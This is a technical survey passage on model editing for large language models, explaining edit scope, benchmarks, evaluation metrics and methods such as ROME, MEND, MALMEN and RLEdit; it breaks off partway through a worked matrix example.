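# Scalability and scope of model editing methods for large language models

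## What a model edit is and how its success is measured

Model editing is a family of techniques for changing how a trained large language model responds to chosen inputs while leaving its other responses alone. Some of what a model learns from its training text is wrong, and some goes out of date as governments change and companies move. Retraining the model from scratch would correct these errors but is very expensive, so researchers look for small changes to make to the finished model. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues. Early work dealt almost entirely with single facts, and the vocabulary and tests were developed for facts too, which is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a stereotype or a rude manner.

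### The edit and its scope

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In one example from CounterFact, a standard set of edit requests, the subject is Gazi University, the relation is the location of its headquarters, the old object is Ankara, and the new object is Glasgow, which is deliberately false. The model should complete "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Ankara" before the edit and "Glasgow" after it.

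Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give the usual definition. Let $f_\theta$ be the model, a function from inputs to answers with weights $\theta$. The edit request is an input $x_e$ together with a wanted answer $y_e$ that the model does not yet give. The edited model $f_{\theta_e}$ should then satisfy

$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = y_e \;\text{ for every } x \in I, \qquad f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x) \;\text{ for every } x \in O.$$

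Here $I$ is the edit scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change, and $O$ is the set of inputs unrelated to the edit.

The notion of edit scope comes from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which counts an input as in scope if the edit affects its correct answer. In the paper's example, the edit makes Boris Johnson the answer to "Who is the UK's prime minister?" Rephrasings of that question are in scope. So are the claim that Theresa May is prime minister, which the model should now mark as false, and the question "Where is Boris Johnson prime minister?" "Boris Johnson" is not the right reply to either of those, so the formula above, read literally, fits only the rephrasings. A fuller version would replace $y_e$ with the answer that follows from the edit for each $x$, and somebody would have to work out those answers.

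Model edits fail mostly on inputs near the boundary of the edit's scope. Mitchell and colleagues call an in-scope input hard if answering it takes some reasoning, and an out-of-scope input hard if it resembles the edit. For instance, an edit to the class of the ship USS Lawrence should not change the answer to a similar question about the class of USS Sumner. When they made ten edits at once to a question-answering model, including hard inputs in the test lowered the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning from 0.57 to 0.32, and that of MEND, a method built for editing, from 0.82 to 0.48.

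Even for a plain fact, an edit's scope can be a matter of choice. If an edit records that Gazi University moved to Glasgow this year, the answer to "Where was it in 1990?" should stay Ankara, but if the edit corrects a mistake, that answer should change too. Salehoof and colleagues describe a benchmark for time-dependent facts that scores the old answer separately, as history. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and they specify it with sample inputs that fall inside the scope and others that fall outside it.

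### What changes inside the model

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, its hidden state. This vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that served for many early experiments. Layer $l$ makes two additions to the hidden state of token $i$:

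$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward block, which handles one token at a time and has two weight matrices. The first matrix turns the hidden state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function adjusts the entries, and the second, called the down-projection matrix, returns the result to the original length.

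Most localised edits target the down-projection matrix $W$ because it can be read as a store that takes in a vector called a key, $k$, and returns a vector called a value, $v$, so that $Wk = v$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the key at the last token of "Gazi University" identifies the subject, and that the value carries what the model has learned about it, including its association with Ankara. An edit must find a value that leads to "Glasgow" and alter $W$ so that this key returns it, while other keys return nearly the same values as before.

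Describing part of a model as a store of knowledge is an interpretation that not everyone accepts. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls the way models organise knowledge largely an enigma, and cites the objection that neurons with readable patterns do not necessarily store anything. Salehoof and colleagues describe research that found commonsense knowledge spread across both attention and feed-forward layers, which makes a single matrix a less promising target for editing that kind of knowledge.

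### From one matrix to the whole network

The most local method in common use is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues. It changes the down-projection matrix of a single layer, the eighteenth in GPT-2 XL. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over a few layers. Both are locate-then-edit methods, which first select the weights to change and then calculate the change.

A trained editor, or hypernetwork, is a small auxiliary network that turns an edit request into weight changes. The best-known example is MEND. It starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to make the new answer more likely. Computing the gradient requires running the request through the full model and working backwards from the output, but MEND changes only selected matrices, in practice in several of the last layers.

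LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. An engineer can attach these adapters to one layer or all layers. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model.

"Whole-network" can therefore mean that a method uses information from the whole network, puts adapters throughout it, or rewrites all of its weights. These approaches differ greatly in the resources they require and in risk. Published labels are of limited help in telling them apart. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) classifies ROME and MEMIT as local modification and MEND as global optimisation, although MEND also changes only some of the layers.

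In model editing comparisons, "fine-tuning" can mean training only a small part of the model. Meng and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline adjusts the down-projection matrix of one layer. Yao and colleagues, to save computing, likewise fine-tune only the part that ROME would edit. When ROME beats fine-tuning in these comparisons, it beats another way of changing one small part of the model, which is not evidence about training the whole network.

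Some methods change no weights. SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues, stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to determine whether one applies to each new input. Researchers count this as model editing, although it doesn't require choosing which layers to change.

### Three kinds of scaling

A claim that an editing method scales can refer to the size of the model, the number of edits in one weight update (batch editing), or the number of updates made one after another to the same model (sequential editing). Thede and colleagues' notation distinguishes the last two. Requests arrive in batches $U_1, \dots, U_B$, and batch $U_b$ turns model $f^{b-1}$ into $f^b$, which must answer the new requests and all the earlier ones. Ten thousand edits could be a single batch or ten thousand batches of one. In much published work, the experimenters make one edit, test it and undo it before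 making the next, which involves neither batch nor sequential editing.

Success on one of these counts does not reliably predict success on the others. In Yao and colleagues' tests on single edits, ROME gave the new answer 99% of the time on both GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), but only 22% of the time on OPT (13 billion). ROME did worse on OPT because it has to invert a matrix that has no inverse in that model, not because of the model's size. MEMIT maintained its success rate in batches of up to 1,000 edits, though it disturbed unrelated answers more at 1,000. When edits were made in sequence, ROME worked well for ten edits but had degraded by a hundred.

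Longer streams of edits are harder still. Thede and colleagues fed real-world updates to Llama-2-7B, and both ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred. LoRA training did better, with accuracy on each new batch averaging 63% over the whole stream of about half a million questions, compared with 50% for the unedited model.

### The test sets

Researchers mostly use two sets of edit requests. The older, zsRE, consists of questions with true answers. One record pairs the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the answer 1958. It also includes a clumsy rephrasing of that question ("What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?") and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, whose answer the edit should not change.

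Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from false statements because a model may already assign substantial probability to a true answer, which makes the edit look easier than it is. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement, such as that Gazi University is based in Glasgow, along with two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the old object. For Gazi University, these subjects are other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society. These are the organisations that an edited model is most likely to place in Glasgow by mistake.

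WikiBigEdit, from Thede and colleagues, is closer to what a company maintaining a model would face. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs, drawn from changes to the Wikidata knowledge base between February and July 2024 and grouped into eight time steps. One of the easier questions is "Which continent is Krasnodar a part of?", and another question is about Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor. The set also has reworded questions, some in the voice of a pirate or a detective, and questions that combine two updates. For example, one update is that the podcast is named after the iPod, and another is that Apple makes the iPod. The combined question doesn't mention the iPod, and its answer is "Apple".

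### Scoring an edit

Suppose someone makes the Gazi University edit on a model with 8 billion parameters. The outcomes below are invented, but the prompts for the first three criteria come from the real record.

Reliability, which some papers call efficacy, is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}$$

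The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The model completes the prompt with "Glasgow", so the score is 100%. Generalisation uses the same formula with paraphrases in place of $x_e$. The model completes "Gazi University is headquartered in" correctly but still outputs "Ankara" for the other paraphrase, so the score is 50%.

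CounterFact uses a more lenient rule, counting an edit as successful if the new object is more probable than the old one after the edit. For example, if an edit is meant to replace "Ankara" with "Glasgow", and the edited model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 25%, "Ankara" 20% and "Istanbul" 30%, the edit passes even though the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Locality is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the edited and the original model agree:

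$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in O}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

Nine of the ten Ankara organisations keep their old answer and the Turkish Historical Society moves to Glasgow, for a score of 90%.

These three criteria are still standard, and *EvoEdit* (2025), which presents a newer locate-then-edit method, lists the same ones. Improving one score can lower another, so Meng and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one score is low. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100, 96 and 75 on CounterFact, for a combined 89. Fine-tuning one layer scored 100, 88 and 40, for a combined 65. The third score comes from the neighbourhood prompts, on which the unedited model scored 78, so fine-tuning lowered it greatly and ROME only slightly.

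The zsRE locality score missed that damage almost completely. On its unrelated questions, the unedited model scored 24.2 and the fine-tuned one 23.2. This is partly because the questions are too remote from the edit, and partly because common practice departs from the formula. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators compare the edited model's answers with those printed in the dataset instead of with the unedited model's. Liu and colleagues found that, on 2,000 zsRE locality questions, an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the printed answer only about 33% of the time. On the rest it still scored 37.6% under teacher forcing, which scores each word after feeding the model the correct preceding words. They propose measuring how far the edit shifts the model's probabilities for the next token after the question,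 with a baseline called the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. This follows the definition much more closely and also detects shifts too small to change the top answer.

Portability is accuracy on questions whose answers follow from the edit. Yao and colleagues test it by renaming the subject, reversing the relation, or asking a question that takes one further step of reasoning. For example, after an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student, not Dublin. Suppose another edit moves Gazi University's headquarters to Glasgow. The reversed question does not work here because many institutions have headquarters in Glasgow. If the model places "Gazi Üniversitesi" in Glasgow but gives Turkey as the country of its headquarters, it has answered one of two questions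 correctly, so portability is 50%. In tests, GPT-J correctly answered 51% of the one-step questions after edits with ROME and 11% after edits with MEND.

Researchers measure capability, which has no formula of its own, by comparing the model's scores before and after an edit on general tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) or GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). A drop on MMLU from 65.0 to 64.6 would be small for one edit but alarming if every further edit lowered the score by as much.

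Efficiency is the time and memory an edit takes, say four seconds and 30 gigabytes for this edit. The time depends on whether preparation is included. Yao and colleagues measured half a second for ten MEND edits on GPT-J and 147 seconds for ten ROME edits, but MEND had first needed more than seven hours of training. ROME also needs statistics that are computed once per model, which can take hours or days.

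### Behaviours without a subject or an object

Yao and colleagues note that personality, emotions, opinions and beliefs also fall within the reach of model editing, and that few people had explored them. An early attempt, by Mitchell and colleagues, shows what has to give way. Their request takes the form "Topic: jazz, Sentiment: positive", with no wanted answer, because countless replies would satisfy it. Exact matching is useless here, so they prepare positive and negative replies on the topic and calculate

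$$\sigma(l_e^+ - l_e^-)\cdot\min\left(1,\; e^{\,l_e^+ - l_{base}^+}\right)$$

where $l^+$ and $l^-$ are the average log-probabilities per token of replies with the right and the wrong sentiment, under the edited model ($e$) or the original one ($base$). The first factor, in which $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1, rewards the right sentiment. The second penalises a model that has drifted off the topic. On a small dialogue model, MEND and another gradient-based editor scored about 0.5, no better than chance, while SERAC scored 0.99.

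An edit about jazz at least has a topic that sets its scope, since prompts about jazz are in scope and all others are not. Politeness has no topic, and almost any prompt can get a rude reply, so nearly every input is in scope and $O$ has hardly any inputs left for testing locality. A politeness edit should change the manner of each answer but keep its content, which the definition at the start cannot express because it only sorts whole inputs into those that change and those that do not. There may also be exceptions, and no knowledge base lists the right answers for them. A polite model should perhaps still write an insult for a character in a novel, or give a blunt review to a user who wants one.

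Localised methods are also difficult to apply in practice to behaviours such as politeness. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, but a request for politeness has no subject. Editing such a behaviour requires another way to choose the layer, as well as example prompts and a judge of the replies in place of a definition of scope.

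## Trained editors that write across layers (MEND and its successors)

A trained editor starts from an input and a wanted answer and doesn't need a subject from which to take a key. In principle, it can therefore handle a request for politeness as well as one about Gazi University, if there are training examples of such edits. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) to fix a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. A gradient step on one example makes the new answer more likely, but it isn't designed to extend the change to rephrasings of the question or to protect unrelated answers. MEND's editor learns to turn the raw gradient into a weight change that carries over to rephrasings and leaves unrelated answers intact.

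### From d² numbers to 2d

The obstacle was the size of the gradient, which has as many entries as the weight matrix itself. For a matrix with $d = 10{,}000$ rows and columns, the editor would take in 100 million numbers and return another 100 million. Even a linear map that returned only two vectors of length $d$, from which to build the update, would need $d^2 \times 2d = 2d^3$ weights. Editing one matrix would therefore take two trillion weights, while the largest model that Mitchell and colleagues tested had 11 billion.

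The gradient for a single token contains far fewer independent numbers than this. Let $u$ be the vector that enters the matrix $W$, let $v = Wu$ be the vector that comes out, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $v$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $v_i$, which contains the term $W_{ij}u_j$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^\top.$$

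Every row of the gradient is the vector $u$ multiplied by one number from $\delta$. These two vectors contain 20,000 numbers in total and determine all 100 million entries exactly. Backpropagation already computes both. A request with several tokens has one such pair of vectors per token, and its gradient is the sum of the pairs' products. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds up the results.

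### One edit, step by step

One zsRE record asks which continent Mount Andrews is on, and the wanted answer is South America. The model first processes the question and the answer while the program saves $u$ for each token at each editable matrix. Backpropagation then supplies the matching $\delta$. MEND rescales both vectors, whose raw sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude, and joins them into one vector $z$. The editor network computes

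$$h = z + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1z + b) + o_1\big), \qquad g(z) = h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2V_2h + o_2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ replaces negative entries with zero and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrices $U$ and $V$ are thin, as in LoRA, which keeps the editor small. The output has the same length as $z$ and splits into a pseudo-activation $\tilde u$ and a pseudo-delta $\tilde\delta$, which take the places of $u$ and $\delta$ in the update:

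$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_i \tilde\delta_i \tilde u_i^\top.$$

The sum runs over tokens, and $\alpha$ is a step size that training sets separately for each layer.

$U_1$ and $U_2$ start at zero, so the untrained editor returns its input unchanged and the first edits resemble ordinary gradient steps. In a test on continuing Wikipedia passages with an 82-million-parameter model, edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.27 when the editor started from random weights instead, and to 0.02 without the rescaling.

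To save parameters, MEND uses one set of $U$, $V$ and $b$ for all matrices of the same shape. The matrices in a standard feed-forward block have two shapes, so two sets are enough for any number of layers. Only the scales $s$, the offsets $o$ and the step size differ between layers. Giving each matrix its own editor did not raise edit success in the same test.

During training, the editor makes an edit and the edited model then answers two other questions. One is a rephrasing, $x'$, such as "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?" The other, $x_{loc}$, is a random question, such as which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to. The training loss is

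$$L_{\text{MEND}} = -0.1\,\log p_{\tilde W}(y' \mid x') + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big).$$

The first term of the loss falls as the right answer to the rephrasing becomes more probable. The second term, for locality, is the KL divergence on the random question. Training updates the editor by backpropagating the loss through the edited weights, while the language model keeps its original weights for the next example. The loss does not require the request to be a fact, and later researchers trained MEND on personality.

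The locality term uses random questions, whose answers are easy to preserve, so it offers little protection for related questions that the edit should not affect. After an edit that made Opel the manufacturer of the Astra, a model with 770 million parameters still gave the right makers for the Mustang and the Wrangler, but it named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf.

The formula would work for any layer, but Mitchell and colleagues edited only the feed-forward matrices in the last three blocks of GPT-style models, six matrices in all. In T5, they edited the feed-forward matrices in the last two blocks of both the encoder and the decoder. Editing the attention matrices of the same blocks worked less well, with a success rate of 0.54 on GPT-J, compared with 0.88 for the feed-forward matrices.

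The questions in the loss also affect what an edit achieves. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the rephrasings with questions whose answers follow from the edit. If the new fact is that Keir Starmer became prime minister, the edited model has to say when the prime minister was born. They also let the editor start from a plain sentence instead of a question and answer. On a model with 1 billion parameters, they tested follow-up questions whose answers do not appear in the edited sentence. The unedited model got 9.2% right and MEND 8.2%, while PropMEND got 19.3% with the same training facts and the same three layers as MEND. Editing the best layers, which were lower than MEND's usual ones, raised this to 22.4%, the same score as putting the new fact in the prompt. On a second, synthetic test set, PropMEND fell from 64.0% to 17.7% when both the relations and the entities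 were new to the editor, so much of what it had learned was specific to its training questions.

### The tests of 2021

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with fine-tuning and with two earlier learned methods, KnowledgeEditor and ENN (Editable Neural Networks). KnowledgeEditor is a recurrent network that reads the request and rescales the gradient with a mask. ENN trains the language model itself, without a separate editor, until an ordinary gradient step makes a good edit. Edit success in the table is accuracy averaged over the edited question and its rephrasings. The GPT models had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten specified tokens, and the T5 models answered zsRE questions.

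| Method | GPT-Neo (2.7B) | GPT-J (6B) | T5-XL (2.8B) | T5-XXL (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with a locality penalty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The paper presented MEND as the only method that effectively edited models above 10 billion parameters. It tested one such model, T5-XXL, on which fine-tuning came within two points of MEND. Drawdown, the loss of performance on other data, was below 0.001 for every method on that model, too little to distinguish them. MEND's advantage was clearer on GPT-J, where fine-tuning raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 0.125 and MEND raised it by 0.031. All the methods changed the same few matrices, so the paper again did not test fine-tuning the whole network.

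ENN is missing from the table because it needed too much memory. It has to keep a second copy of the model and compute gradients for every weight, even if the edit changes only the last layer. On small models it did as well as MEND or better, scoring 0.93 against MEND's 0.86 on the 82-million-parameter model. MEND's main advance in 2021 was making learned editing fit on a single GPU. Its high success rates are also partly due to lenient scoring. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEND's reliability on zsRE with Llama-2-7b-chat fell from 0.967 to 0.288 when the model had to answer without teacher forcing.

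### Many edits in one update

MEND makes a batch of edits by adding up their separate weight changes. On a small question-answering model, edit success fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.89 for 25 and 0.67 for 125. Part of this drop came from tuning. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) reached 0.91 for 125 edits with a different balance between the two terms of the loss, though drawdown rose from 0.012 to 0.040.

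More fundamentally, each weight change also acts on the keys of the other edits. Suppose two keys $u_1$ and $u_2$ have length one and overlap, with $u_1 \cdot u_2 = 0.6$, and their values need to change by $d$ and $-d$. The updates $S_1 = d\,u_1^\top$ and $S_2 = -d\,u_2^\top$ each work perfectly alone. Added together, they change the value for the first key by only $d - 0.6d = 0.4d$, less than half the intended change. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 would make both edits correct, but with thousands of keys, no single multiplier can correct every edit.

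Tan and colleagues' method, MALMEN, looks for the matrix that comes closest to satisfying every request. It keeps MEND's editor network but uses each proposed update $S_j$ only to calculate the wanted change in value, $d_j = S_ju_j$. With the keys as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the wanted changes as the columns of $D$, it solves

$$\min_S \; \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad S^* = DU^\top(UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

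The $\lambda$ term favours small changes and guarantees that the inverse exists. Without it, there would be no inverse when there are fewer keys than dimensions. For 512 zsRE edits on GPT-2, this solution had a reliability of 99.7%, compared with 52.2% for adding the updates and zero for the same solution without $\lambda$.

Memory was the other limit. Training MEND connects the editor to the language model and backpropagates through both at once, which means keeping the editor's intermediate results for every token of every edit. MALMEN separates the two. The edited model first answers the rephrasings and unrelated questions in small groups while the program accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited matrices. That gradient takes the same space however many edits there are. A formula converts it into a gradient for each $d_j$:

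$$\nabla_{d_j} L = \nabla_{\tilde W} L \,(UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}u_j.$$

The editor then runs again, also in small groups, and backpropagation starts from these values. This gives the same result as the joint procedure.

In this way, Tan and colleagues applied up to 16,384 edits at once to GPT-J, changing the down-projection matrix in each of the last six blocks. At 8,192 edits, reliability was 99.7% and generalisation 92.8%. On T5-XL, one side effect was that fragments of edited answers appeared in unrelated ones. For example, the model placed the characters of *Sex and the City* in "San York City" and credited "Michael/DC" with the most platinum albums.

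### Training on a model that keeps changing

One large batch doesn't help if corrections arrive week by week. MEND and MALMEN train their editors on the gradients of one fixed model, and every edit changes that model. After enough edits, the editor receives gradients unlike any in its training. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made 8,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B in 400 batches of 20. Reliability at the end was 0% for MEND and 10% for MALMEN.

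Retraining the editor after every three batches left MEND at zero and brought MALMEN only to 12%, so an outdated editor cannot fully explain the collapse. Retraining adapts the editor to the current weights but does not train it to protect earlier edits, and it cannot undo damage those edits have already done. The collapse was not universal. On Gemma-2-9B, MALMEN stayed 95% reliable through 8,000 edits to true-or-false judgements, though only 47% reliable on zsRE.

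All these editors train on some combination of an editing loss and a locality loss, as the comparison in *EMSEdit* (2025) sets out. Li and colleagues' method, RLEdit, applies that loss to a whole sequence of edits. At step $t$ of a training run, the program computes the gradient on the model as the previous edits have left it, the editor turns this into an update $\Delta_t$, and the model carries the update into the next step. The reward for the step is

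$$r_t = -\Big(\sum_{i=t-k}^{t} \mu^{\,t-i}\big(L_{e,i} + \lambda_{loc} L_{loc,i}\big) + \eta\|\Delta_t\|^2\Big).$$

The sum covers the current edit and the previous $k = 10$. With $\mu = 0.95$, an edit from ten steps back still counts for about 60% as much as the current one. The locality loss $L_{loc}$ compares the model with the unedited original, so slow drift also lowers the reward. The last term penalises large updates. The program adds up the rewards and adjusts the editor only at the end of the sequence.

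The paper describes this as reinforcement learning, with the editor as agent and the language model as its environment, but it involves little trial and error because the program backpropagates the summed loss into the editor, much as MEND does. The key feature is that the editor trains on models that already contain its own earlier edits. RLEdit's reliability was 89% after the 8,000 edits that had reduced MEND's to zero. The same training procedure also improved MEND's and MALMEN's own designs, which suggests that the procedure accounts for much of the gain.

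### Choosing the layers for each edit

RLEdit still writes to the same matrices for every edit. In Llama-3-8B, where two matrices called gate and up replace the first feed-forward matrix, it changes the gate matrix in layers 11 to 15 and the up matrix in layers 18 to 24 for zsRE. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) suspected that most edits do not need all twelve. Their method, *HiEdit*, adds a second small network that scores the twelve matrices from their gradient vectors and selects six, and an editor like RLEdit's then writes only to those. The selecting network's reward is the reward for editing the chosen six minus the reward for editing all twelve, so it is positive only when leaving matrices out improves the result.

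Wang and colleagues made 8,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, one at a time. The table gives their results for MEND-style editors, in percent. Retention is the score on the earliest edits, measured after the last edit.

| Matrices edited each time | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 36.6 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| All twelve (RLEdit) | 80.1 | 78.7 | 27.0 | 63.4 |
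| Six at random, when editing only | 81.0 | 79.4 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Six at random, in training too | 80.1 | 78.3 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| Six with the largest gradients | 74.6 | 72.8 | 23.3 | 58.9 |
| Six chosen by HiEdit | 83.6 | 81.9 | 41.8 | 73.7 |

HiEdit improves retention by about ten points over RLEdit, but choosing six matrices at random accounts for six of those points. On these figures, much of the gain comes from editing fewer matrices, whichever ones are left out. This is uncertain because the paper describes the random controls as MEND-style but lists them beside HiEdit's scores with MALMEN-style editors. If the controls were also MALMEN-style, random selection did slightly worse than editing all twelve matrices, which scored 70.7 on retention, and nearly all the gain would come from the choice of matrices. Selecting the matrices with the largest gradients did worse than editing all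 of them, so gradient size is a poor guide to where an edit belongs.

HiEdit's locality score is higher than the unedited model's, which preserving the original model's answers cannot alone explain. The score measures agreement with the reference answers, so a model can also raise it by getting better at zsRE questions in general.

These results provide little evidence about whole-network editing. The paper's "full-layer" update covers twelve of the 96 feed-forward matrices in Llama-3-8B, all in a range that had proved favourable in earlier experiments. HiEdit is also sparse only within each edit. It selected layer 13 in more than 88% of 2,000 sampled edits but varied the other layers, so a long sequence of edits can still change all twelve matrices.

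Tan and colleagues observed the opposite: editing more layers usually gave better results. They made one large update, whereas HiEdit makes thousands of updates in sequence. Both findings would make sense if editing more layers improves a single update but also does a little damage each time, which builds up over a long sequence.

PropMEND includes a more direct comparison, although it uses ordinary training on one fact at a time instead of a trained editor. Liu and colleagues trained either all the weights of their 16-layer model or only three of its layers. On questions whose answer appears in the new sentence, accuracy reached 76% with all the weights trained and 42% with three layers. On questions that the edit should not have affected and whose answers are not in the sentence, accuracy fell from 28% to 16% with all the weights trained and to 26% with three layers. They did not apply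 their trained editor to every layer because it would have taken too much memory.

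## Calculated edits to one layer or a few (ROME and MEMIT)

ROME calculates the change to a matrix with a formula, so unlike MEND and its successors, it has no editor to train. Meng and colleagues chose which matrix to change beforehand by running an experiment they called causal tracing on the unedited model.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the clean run, the program saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle", enough to make a wrong answer likely. The third run has the same noise, but at one chosen token and layer the program puts back the hidden state from the clean run and lets the remaining layers continue from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried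 information on which the answer depends. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here $o$ is the correct answer, $P_*[o]$ is its probability in the corrupted run, and the first term is its probability after the state $h_i^{(l)}$ of token $i$ at layer $l$ is restored.

Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a state at the last token of the prompt, near the top of the network, recovered much of the loss, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from that position. They also found a new site at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, where restoring one state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

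To see which part of each layer was responsible, they restored only the outputs of feed-forward blocks, ten layers at a time. Doing this at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

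Individual facts do not always follow the average pattern. When the model recalled that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo, "Mitsubishi" was the decisive word and "Electric" hardly mattered. ROME still takes its key from the subject's last token in such cases.

### ROME in three steps

Suppose the edit should make the model place Gazi University in Glasgow. ROME first finds the key, $k_*$. It runs the model on about fifty short texts that end in "Gazi University", each with a different random opening. At the chosen layer, it records the vector that enters the down-projection matrix at the last token of the name. It then averages these vectors to get the key, because the words before a name affect the vector.

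The second step finds a value that leads to the new answer. The program replaces the output of the feed-forward block at that token with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, while all the weights stay fixed. The value $v_*$ is the $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big).$$

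$P_z$ is the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, and $P$ is the unedited model's. The new answer $o^*$ is "Glasgow", $p$ is the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and the $x_j$ are $N$ random openings. The first term makes "Glasgow" probable. The second term penalizes changes in the model's predictions for the prompt $p'$, "Gazi University is a", so that the model still treats Gazi University as a university.

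In the third step, ROME changes the matrix so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. The new matrix $\hat W$ should minimise $\|\hat WK - V\|^2$, the total squared error on the old pairs, while satisfying $\hat Wk_* = v_*$ exactly. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

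$W$ is the old matrix, and $C = KK^\top$ measures how much the old keys use each direction. $C$ is usually called the keys' covariance, although the mean is not subtracted. The vector $\Lambda$ is the required change in value, $v_* - Wk_*$, divided by a number chosen so that the new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. The formula doesn't require a list of all the keys a model uses, which nobody has. It needs only $C$, which ROME estimates once per model from Wikipedia text.

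To derive the update, Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can, so $WC = VK^\top$. The constraint $\hat Wk_* = v_*$ adds one term with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, so the new matrix satisfies $\hat WC = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. The constraint then determines $\Lambda$.

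Two dimensions are enough to show what $C$ does. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

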